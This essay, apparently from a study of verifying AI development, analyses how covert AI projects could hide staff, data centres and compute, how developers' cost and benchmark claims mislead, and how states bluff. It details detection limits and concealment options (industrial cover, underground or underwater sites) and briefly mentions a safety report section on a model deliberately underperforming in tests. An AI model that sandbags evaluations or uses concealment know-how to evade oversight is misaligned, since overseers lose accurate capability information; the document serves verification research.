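Pay and housing are harder to disguise than titles, because a project has to offer enough to make specialists move. China's bonuses and housing subsidies appeared in policy documents that reporters could read. Such documents show which skills a state badly wants, but seldom who accepted the money. A trading company's "consultant" who suddenly buys an expensive flat near a guarded laboratory would look suspicious, but mainly to neighbours and tax officials.

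Recruitment also gives information to people who turn down the job. If one candidate in five accepts, a project has to approach 500 specialists to hire 100, and the 400 who remain outside it know that someone wanted their skills. Two current ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. People who refuse an offer may know nothing about the project itself, but they can identify the recruiter and the kind of work on offer.

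### Profiles and adverts that exaggerate

The same data can also make a project look bigger than it is. People who do routine programming may call themselves AI researchers because the title pays better, and former employees forget to update their profiles. At a company of DeepSeek's size, 13 former employees who still listed it as their employer would inflate a head count by 10%.

Job adverts are worse, because the number online depends on how long each one stays up:

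Adverts visible = adverts posted per month × months each stays online

A laboratory that posts ten job adverts a month and removes each one after a month will have ten online. If it starts leaving each one up for six months, it will eventually have 60, although it is hiring no faster. An analyst can avoid mistaking this increase for faster hiring by counting only the new adverts each month. She can also check whether new employees appear on professional networks some months later. If they don't, the adverts may be stale, the laboratory may be trying to impress investors, or the new staff may have been told not to list their jobs.

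Even careful counts of known researchers leave out the people an organization most wants to hide. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, with Peking and Tsinghua universities at the top of the ranking. Such a count cannot locate an engineer who works under an alias, and it may still list a professor under her university when she now spends most of her time on a classified project.

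## Hiding data centres and their power use

A large data centre is harder to disguise than a specialist, who can work under a false name. Nearly all the electricity the centre's computers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside, where satellites can photograph it.

### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI gives a wide margin of error for the power estimates it bases on cooling equipment. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be between half and twice what its model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and its analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Huawei's data centre at Horinger, which it puts at 170 megawatts, that means a likely range of 121 to 238 megawatts. Such an estimate can distinguish a huge project from a modest one,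 but it could not show whether a site had exceeded a limit of 200 megawatts.

Analysts who expect every site to look American can miss one that nobody has tried to hide. American substations are mostly open lots full of electrical equipment, while those in China are often inside a building, with only the cables visible. The Federation of American Scientists notes that substations in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors.

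Construction is hard to hide because it changes a large area over a long time. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation, and free satellite images are sharp enough to show the ground being cleared. Images from this stage can also show where the racks will stand, before a roof covers the floor. The Federation used such images to check announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the Emirates. The developer, Khazna, said on 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be nearing completion only in August. (Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase.)

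The equipment outside a data centre can also differ from what its paperwork lists. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The number found also depends on how hard people search. Epoch AI's database covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and 46% in December 2026. Most of the sites added between those dates had probably never been hidden from satellites.

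Data centres also draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less when they are closed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using infrared satellites to look for this steady use, since chips that run constantly may keep a building at nearly the same temperature all day. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a working data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Heat does not show what computers are used for, and the ones in Rockdale were mining bitcoin.

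### How small a site satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how these signs weaken as a site shrinks, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The table's rows for the three smaller sizes follow the paper's descriptions. The top row lists the signs that Epoch AI and the Federation look for at large sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment | What resembles it |
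|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Extensive cooling plant, rows of generators, usually a substation | Few buildings, though smelters and chip factories also draw a lot of power steadily |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
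| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | A large share of all commercial buildings |

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has more cooling than is usual for a building of its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. If every data centre of this kind had a tower, one in a small building would be about 33 times as likely to have one as other small commercial buildings (a likelihood ratio of 33). A site of 100 H100-equivalents uses a type of air conditioning found on 43% of all commercial buildings, so the likelihood ratio for that equipment is at most 2.3.

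The statistics are less clear for data centres with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, so seeing them would also give a ratio of about 33. That does not narrow a nationwide search enough, because 3% of a million buildings is 30,000, and almost none of those would contain a hidden data centre. Larger sites are easier to pick out mainly because their cooling towers stand in tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small units on the roofs of some offices.

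Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The limit comes from one small study by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that distinguishes data centres from other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well under 10. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites. They give no rate of false alarms, which matters as much as the misses. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads in a search of a million buildings.

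The amount of computing that fits under a limit in megawatts also depends on the chips. At Horinger's efficiency, 10 megawatts would support about 4,800 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1.112 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts, and at that efficiency 10 megawatts would support about 11,800. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit below any given satellite detection limit.

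These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. For example, electricity records would not reveal a site with its own power plant, and foreign analysts need the utility's cooperation to see those records. This does not mean that such sites are likely. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the effects of active concealment are very uncertain, and the million or so chips they cannot trace to an owner give only a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden site.

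Spreading the work over many small sites would weaken all these physical signs, though Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip to remain useful.

### India's hidden test preparations

In 1998 India prepared nuclear tests at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, knowing that American satellites were watching the site. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) recounts that US agencies had spotted earlier preparations there in late 1995. American diplomats protested, and many observers credit them with persuading India to call off that test. But the protest may also have taught India what the satellites could see.

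Indian teams worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spots by dawn, according to Clark (2021). They hid signs of the shafts with netting and covered the cables with sand and local plants. Over the radio, they used code names for the shafts, including "White House" and "Taj Mahal". Scientists travelled in small groups under false identities, after telling people they were going to a conference.

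India's nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 took the United States by surprise. An analysis of satellite orbits published by the Federation of American Scientists (1998) found that the tests fell in the middle of a gap in coverage, two and a half hours before an American radar satellite could next observe the site. India may have chosen the time deliberately, but the analysis also found that long gaps occurred regularly, so the timing could have been chance. India confirmed the tests the same day, so the gap could have hidden only last-minute work and some of the clearing up.

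Concealment only partly explained the surprise. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, credited India with "an effective denial activity". But when a reporter asked how much of the episode was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he answered "About equal" (briefing reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, 1998). US agencies had one analyst regularly working on the problem. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says satellite images could have given early warning but nobody analysed them in time.

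Jeremiah's review later put ten analysts on the problem for five days. With hindsight, they could piece together signs that something was happening. However, similar activity had gone on at Pokhran for much of the decade, so each sign had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an analyst in May 1998 would have had trouble telling final preparations from routine work.

The Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office that March, had publicly given one of the better warnings by promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". American officials assumed that the party would not risk the economic cost, and Indian leaders reassured them that no hasty step was likely. Jeremiah doubted press reports that India had also staged missile preparations as a diversion.

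The builders of a data centre cannot copy this method closely. Construction takes many months, and the cooling plant has to run whenever the computers do, so they cannot restore the site's old appearance each morning. As with the 1995 protest, a government that accuses another of running a secret data centre may have to reveal which sign gave it away, and the next site may lack that sign. Epoch AI publishes its whole method, so anyone hiding a data centre can learn what the group looks for without waiting for an accusation. Publication also lets outsiders check the group's estimates.

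### Underground, inside a factory or under water

A concealer could instead choose a location where the usual signs are missing or look normal. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (September 2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser compared three such options. They judged an ordinary industrial building the easiest, an underground site harder and an underwater one the hardest.

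A state could hide a data centre at an industrial plant, where lorries and workers would not look unusual. Smelters, paper mills and chemical works also use power around the clock, so a high, steady load would not stand out. An analyst could still compare the plant's electricity use with its output, much as inspectors compared Iraq's growth media with the amount its hospital tests needed. If a smelter used enough power to make 100,000 tonnes of metal a year but shipped only 60,000, the electricity for the other 40,000 tonnes would need explaining. The comparison requires reliable power and shipping records, which a state can withhold.

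An underground site hides the computers but still has to release their heat. Digging it also takes time and leaves rock to dispose of, although a working mine would provide an excuse for the digging and the rock. US analysts found the Soviet command posts near Moscow by comparing ten years of images. Governments also have instruments for detecting underground construction, and seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these sensors have to be near the site, so they can be used to check a suspected site but not to search a whole country. Damping the vibrations could also prevent detection.

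Underwater data centres exist on a small scale. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Less than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. But the capsule drew only 240 kilowatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts. That would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, and nobody has verified a working underwater capsule that powerful.

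Powering and cooling an underwater data centre would be manageable, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix a fault by cleaning or reseating a cable. Under water, the operator would have to raise the capsule or install a lot of spare equipment beforehand.

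Once running, such a site could be very hard to find. Visible light and radar do not reach it, and the sea carries its heat away:

Temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A data centre that releases 200 megawatts of heat into the sea across a site 100 metres wide would warm the water by 0.3°C, if the heat mixes to a depth of 10 metres and the current is 0.17 metres a second. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would make the rise smaller. In a calm lake the rise could be 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer, which is easier to detect. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from within 5 to 20 kilometres, so they would usually have to be inside territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships and wind farms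 hum at the same frequency.

An underwater data centre would be easiest to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables it would need. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and satellites can find those that switch theirs off. Teague and colleagues also recommend watching the few shipyards that can build pressure-resistant hulls. That sign seems weaker, because some designs fill the capsule with fluid at the same pressure as the surrounding water and so don't need such strong walls. Monitors could also miss a cable that was laid before an agreement took effect or that looked like an ordinary commercial job, though later repairs might bring ships back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site would make sense only for a state that cared more about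 secrecy than about cost or speed.

### Project Blue and other code names

Commercial developers in the United States often hide their plans for data centres, but seldom hide finished ones. Keeping a rich buyer's name secret stops land prices from rising sharply. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, adds that developers want to protect possible tenants' identities, financing terms and engineering designs.

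Quartz (2026) describes the usual methods: shell companies, confidentiality agreements with local officials, options on land signed before any public review, and intermediaries who negotiate for unnamed clients. One landowner was offered 35 times what the property had cost in 1988, with no indication of who was paying.

In Louisiana, at least five state senators and every member of a development board signed confidentiality agreements for a $3.6 billion campus under the names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the agreements came to light through public records requests. State Representative Danny McCormick told Type Investigations (2026) that he had not known about an Amazon data centre planned for the parish he represents, or that other legislators from the area had signed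 agreements about it.

Officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 people, kept a $1 billion Meta data centre secret for more than a year. Wisconsin Watch found that four of the state's seven major data centre projects involved confidentiality agreements, and that there was secrecy around the other three too. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed such agreements, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Because these agreements are so common, the presence of one, like an undisclosed tenant, is almost no evidence that a project is covert.

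Planning documents can also describe data centres in vague terms. *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data*, from Tom's Guide, lists "light industrial", "data processing" and "technology campus" as examples. Some of these terms are used innocently, because many zoning codes are too old to have a category for data centres. Early discussions of "Project Sail" in Coweta County, Georgia, were about rezoning rural land for light industry. The plan is now for nine data centre buildings with more than four million square feet.

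A search for "data centre" could miss such a project, just as a search for "H200" would miss the Chinese tenders that gave only the chip's specifications. Residents and reporters have had more success looking for what the site will need, such as a large plot near power lines, a new substation or a row of generators. Environmental permits for "Project Louie" in Indiana openly describe a campus of six data centre buildings. Company registers can also connect an unfamiliar buyer to people involved in other developments. Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, says in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that it found more than 500 despite the use of holding companies such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. The Texas Tribune describes residents who investigated for themselves and pestered officials at meetings.

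The fullest example is "Project Blue", a 290-acre campus near Tucson, Arizona. In 2023 Pima County signed an agreement to keep Amazon Web Services' role secret for five years or until the project was complete, whichever came first. Arizona Luminaria (2025) reports that the public heard nothing about the project for at least two years. The news site then requested county records and received a one-page project profile that named Amazon. Construction Reporter's *Controversial Project Blue in Arizona Has Amazon Connection, Says Report* states that filings with the state's utility regulator showed the site would get at least 286 megawatts by 2028. The filings gave outsiders an idea of the project's scale without anyone having to break a confidentiality agreement.

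The secrecy itself became a reason to oppose the project. The Arizona Daily Star says it contributed to the city council's unanimous vote in August 2025 against annexing the land. Annexation would have given the site city water. Pima County has since changed its policy so that confidentiality agreements expire 90 days before a public vote.

These discoveries depended on records laws, a regulator that publishes filings and residents who were free to complain. A covert project in a more secretive state might face none of these. Even in Tucson, the name that reporters uncovered went out of date. Amazon withdrew after the developer switched from water to air cooling, and Meta entered talks to replace it, according to three sources in the Arizona Daily Star's *Amazon pulls out of Tucson data center project*. An analyst who had added those 286 megawatts to Amazon's future capacity would have had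 to remove them.

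## Misleading cost and capability claims in model announcements

Satellite images can show a data centre, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer for a model's training cost. Developers also choose many of the test scores that readers see. When their claims mislead, the figures are often accurate, but readers take them to mean more than they do. A well-known example is the training cost of $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 for its V3 model.

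### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million hours of training on the company's H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under an earlier version of the US export rules. It attributes 2.664 million of those hours to pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 to post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant. DeepSeek assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, which gives a training cost of $5.576 million.

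According to the same page of the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The rent is also hypothetical, because DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, buying them would have cost about $61 million.

Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the full cost of developing the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) put it at one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, as investors worried that AI developers would need far fewer chips. SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. This estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's figure because it covers equipment that can train many models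 and serve customers for years, whereas the $5.6 million is the notional rent for a single training run.

A fairer comparison makes the saving smaller, though still large. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million chip-hours to train. At $2 an hour, Llama would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3. For the ratio to be 50, a comparable model would have to cost $280 million.

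### Checking the arithmetic

Outsiders can test whether DeepSeek's hours are plausible with a standard approximation:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter the model uses, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

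The reported 2.788 million hours are about 10 billion seconds, so each chip would have performed roughly 327 trillion useful operations a second. That is 33% of an H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, which is about 989 trillion. Counting only the pre-training hours raises the figure to 35%. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak rate, so the training run needed only about 17% of the 8-bit peak.

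Those rates are ordinary. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, Meta's chips also ran at 33% of their 16-bit peak. V3 needed about an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours and has about an eleventh of its active parameters, so nearly all the saving came from the model's design, and neither hidden chips nor extraordinary efficiency is needed to explain it.

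*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar answer with its own scaling formulas. It predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, roughly 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million was about half of DeepSeek's because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour.

These checks have limits. DeepSeek released the model's weights (the values of its parameters), so outsiders can confirm how many parameters it has and how many it uses per token, but they must rely on the company for the number of training tokens. If V3 had been trained on twice as many tokens as reported, the true number of hours would probably have been about double. The calculation also cannot identify the chips. An H800 does this kind of arithmetic as fast as the H100, which Nvidia was not allowed to sell to China, and differs mainly in having slower connections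 to other chips. A company that used smuggled H100s could therefore report the same number of hours on H800s, and the calculation would not expose the substitution.

### What the final run leaves out

The final run is cheap partly because the developer already knows what works. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly developed family of models, explains that its training time mostly reflects applying the best recipe, not the research that could have made the schedule much longer. For one stage of post-training, the team tried four learning rates (settings for how strongly a model adjusts to each example), each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of 36,864 chip-hours. That is more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's post-training. The two teams used different methods and data, so the ratio is not evidence that DeepSeek misreported anything, but it shows how much a search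 for good settings can add to a stage that a cost table lists at almost no cost.

During post-training, DeepSeek also transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its own R1 models through distillation, in which one model learns from text that another has produced. The 5,000 hours of post-training do not include the computing time used to develop that R1 model.

DeepSeek reported a cost of $294,000 for R1 in a *Nature* paper in September 2025. The figure was even more striking than the one for V3, but it covered only the work of turning V3's base model into R1. The two figures add up to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the cost of research.

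Tables of training costs can easily mix figures that cover different stages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to train their own model, lists published costs in a table and correctly notes that the figure for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, covers only reinforcement learning. Anyone who copied the figure without that note would conclude that M1 cost a tenth as much as DeepSeek-V3.

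| Model | Published cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million | All stages of the final training run |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $294,000 | Turning V3's base model into a reasoning model |
| MiniMax-M1 | $530,000 | Three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips |

Before those three weeks, MiniMax had further pre-trained M1 on 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 has 46 billion active parameters, so at V3's efficiency this pre-training would have taken about 1.8 million chip-hours and cost $3.5 million, more than six times the published figure. This estimate excludes the cost of training the earlier model that MiniMax started from.

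The $5.6 million figure is a reasonable guide to what a competent follower might pay to repeat the final training run, especially since DeepSeek published much of its method, but not to the cost of being first to develop such a model.

The difference between pre-training and the whole project matters for finding covert projects. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would need about 2 megawatts, well below the roughly 10 megawatts at which analysts can reliably identify data centres in satellite images. At DeepSeek's reported speed, pre-training took 54 days. An analyst who treated that as the whole project would look for a small site that is busy for two months. If they also counted the experiments, they would expect more chips or a longer period of activity, and more staff who knew about the project.

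### Disputed use of rivals' outputs

A developer can also save money by training on the outputs of a competitor's model. The competitor has then paid for part of the capability, but that cost does not appear in the developer's accounts.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid doing this to build competing products. DeepSeek replied in the review documents published with its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It said the web pages used to train V3 did contain many answers those models had written. If so, V3 learned from some of their output, as would almost any model trained on recent web pages.

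In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. The evidence is in Anthropic's account records, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

The numbers alone don't show how much such exchanges helped. If each of the 150,000 contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text V3 trained on. But a small amount of well-chosen material can have a large effect late in training. V3's post-training took less than 0.2% of its chip-hours, and DeepSeek credits the distillation in that stage with notably improving the model's reasoning.

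Counting the operations used to train a model would not reveal that it learned from a rival's outputs, because training on a token written by Claude takes as much computing as training on any other. An analyst who assumes that a company developed everything itself will overestimate how fast it could advance if it lost access to its rivals' models. The TSMC dies found in Huawei's chips have a similar effect on forecasts.

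### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can make a model look better by testing many versions and publishing the highest score. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, and a rating system turns the votes into scores. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a famous company, but developers can still tailor models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

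*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Under the usual rating formula, a model with a 100-point lead over its opponent is expected to win 64% of votes, rather than 50%.

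Some of the gain from such testing is luck. With 3,000 votes, an arena score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of ten identical models will on average score about 9 points (1.5 standard errors) too high. The study's experiments on the live arena confirmed that a company could gain even by entering identical models. A gain of 100 points requires variants that really differ in how well they please voters. The winner's score may then be accurate, but it is weak evidence about the released model if the developer releases a different variant.

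According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 private variants before launching Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement advertised second place in LMArena's rankings for Llama 4 Maverick, with a note that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released a different version for download, which later ranked 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta said that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had just left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

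LMArena also disputed the study, arguing that a company does not treat others unfairly by submitting more models for testing, and that scores for models nobody can use do not belong on a public ranking. The second point is reasonable, but readers still need to know how many variants a company tried. A simple safeguard is to test the released version again with new votes, because luck in the first round will not carry over to the second.

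### Leaked questions and unequal tests

A model can also score well because its training data included the test. If it has memorised the answers to some of the questions, its score will be:

Reported score = true score + leaked share × (1 − true score)

A model that would get 60% on questions it had never seen will score 68% if a fifth of the test has leaked into its training data and it answers all the leaked questions correctly. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, since people post test questions online and developers collect text from the web. When Llama 4 came out, Meta denied a rumour that it had deliberately trained the model on test questions.

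The usual defence is to test the model on questions written after its training data was collected. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports results on programming problems dated from January to May 2025 and on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in July. A model that scores much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty was probably trained on some of the old ones.

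A secret test prevents most leaks, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that when a private organisation hides part of how it evaluates models, readers have to trust the evaluator.

The number of attempts affects a model's score even when every question is new. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32. A developer that can always recognise the right answer could therefore report either figure for the same model. In the olympiad comparison on its model card, Google gave its model one attempt per problem but used rivals' results from a best-of-32 procedure. Google stated the difference in a note, but a reader who saw only the chart would have underestimated the Google model's lead.

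Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. DeepSeek claimed that V3 had the best mathematics results among models that do not reason at length before answering, which excludes much of the strongest competition. This was a fair description within its report, and DeepSeek also reported that V3 trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on English factual questions. But people who repeat the mathematics claim can easily omit that it covers only one category of models.

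A recent example is Google's launch of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated fact-check, found that Google's table compared Argon with three rivals on 19 tests. Argon came first outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five. Google had measured Argon's score itself on ten of them. The five losses give readers some reason to trust the table, but Google chose the tests and the rivals. The Vals Index, an outside ranking, also put Argon first, but only 1.9 points ahead of a model missing from Google's table.

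### Why a developer might understate

Most of these methods make the developer look better, but marking a claim down is a mistake when the developer benefits from looking weaker or from seeming to have used less computing power.

Regulation gives developers one motive to understate the computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. By the calculation above, V3 used about a third of that amount. A developer close to the limit would have a reason to leave experiments, or the computing that generated its training data, out of its total, whether or not the rules allow it.

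Export controls give Chinese companies another reason to understate their resources. A company with smuggled chips might report only the legal ones. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's figures, and its chief executive has said that "money has never been the problem for us" but that the bans on advanced chips are. This is a reason to care more about hidden chips than hidden spending. The V3 technical report is little help in finding hidden chips, because it describes only the cluster that trained the model, not everything the company owned.

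A low reported cost can also be good advertising. It makes a company look clever, attracts engineers and may persuade customers that its services will stay cheap. DeepSeek could therefore have benefited from its figure whichever audience it had in mind, and readers can't tell from its motives alone whether the figure was too low.

Understating capability is easier than understating cost, because a developer only has to test badly. It can give the model a single attempt, withhold tools such as a web browser, or stop looking for better prompts. Once a model is public, users will often discover what it can do. To judge an internal model, outsiders would need to know how hard the developer tried to get good results. The model may also underperform on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "deliberate underperformance" in its tests for chemical, biological,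 radiological and nuclear risks.

### DeepMind's two accounts of self-improvement

Google DeepMind made two statements in autumn 2026 that seem to conflict. Its October safety report for Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

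The second statement is weaker than it looks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's phrase, and that the interview never quotes Kavukcuoglu using it or gives a figure for how much the technique helped. Some viral posts then exaggerated the claim, announcing that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. A fact-check of eight such claims found that only three matched the interview.

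The two statements could also both be true, because AI can speed up one part of the work without speeding up the whole by much:

Share of total time saved = share of time the task takes × share of that task's time saved

Faisal gives the 2025 example of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent that made an important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, cutting that part's running time by about 19%. Gemini's total training time fell by only about 1%, which implies that the part had accounted for about 5% of it.

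The News International, citing the safety report, says AI produces more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes made largely by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In a hypothetical example, if coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI halved it, the whole project would take 15% less time. People might disagree about whether that is a major factor or an insignificant one.

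*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar split among observers. Some see the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

A real change between the two statements is a weaker explanation. Google released all four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so the later ones were probably well under way when the safety report came out. Morris (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the interview, quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that nothing big had suddenly changed and crediting investments and bets the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier. That would be around late April or May, when AI was already doing much of the coding but far less than in September.

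The safety report and the interview also had different audiences. Developers have reason to play down acceleration in a safety report. Executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, had good reason to say in the interview that its AI spending was producing results. A month earlier, the company had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day over its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

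The October finding deserves more weight in estimating how fast DeepMind is moving, because it came with measurements and a claim about the whole research process. But it gives no threshold for the word "significant" in its headline, much as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" left room for a wide range of values. The finding fits fairly well with what Kavukcuoglu said on a podcast earlier in November, that AI agents controlled only a small part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini and people still decided the direction.

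## Exaggeration, bluff and planted falsehoods by states

Google DeepMind had one audience for its safety report and another for its newspaper interview. A government has more audiences, including enemies it hopes to deter, enemies who might attack it first, allies, and its own people. It may want some of them to think it strong and others to think it weak, but the same open sources reach them all. Research on military secrecy helps predict whether a government will try to look strong or weak, and records from the Cold War and Iraq provide a partial test of those predictions.

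### Why rivals ignore announcements

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war is costly, so rivals should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In his example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each feels certain to win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%.

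The rivals could avoid such a misjudgement by telling each other about their forces. Fearon argues that they often don't because each also wants a larger share of the $100. A state gains from exaggerating its strength if that deters a challenge or wins concessions. It gains from hiding its strength if disclosure would leave it vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack.

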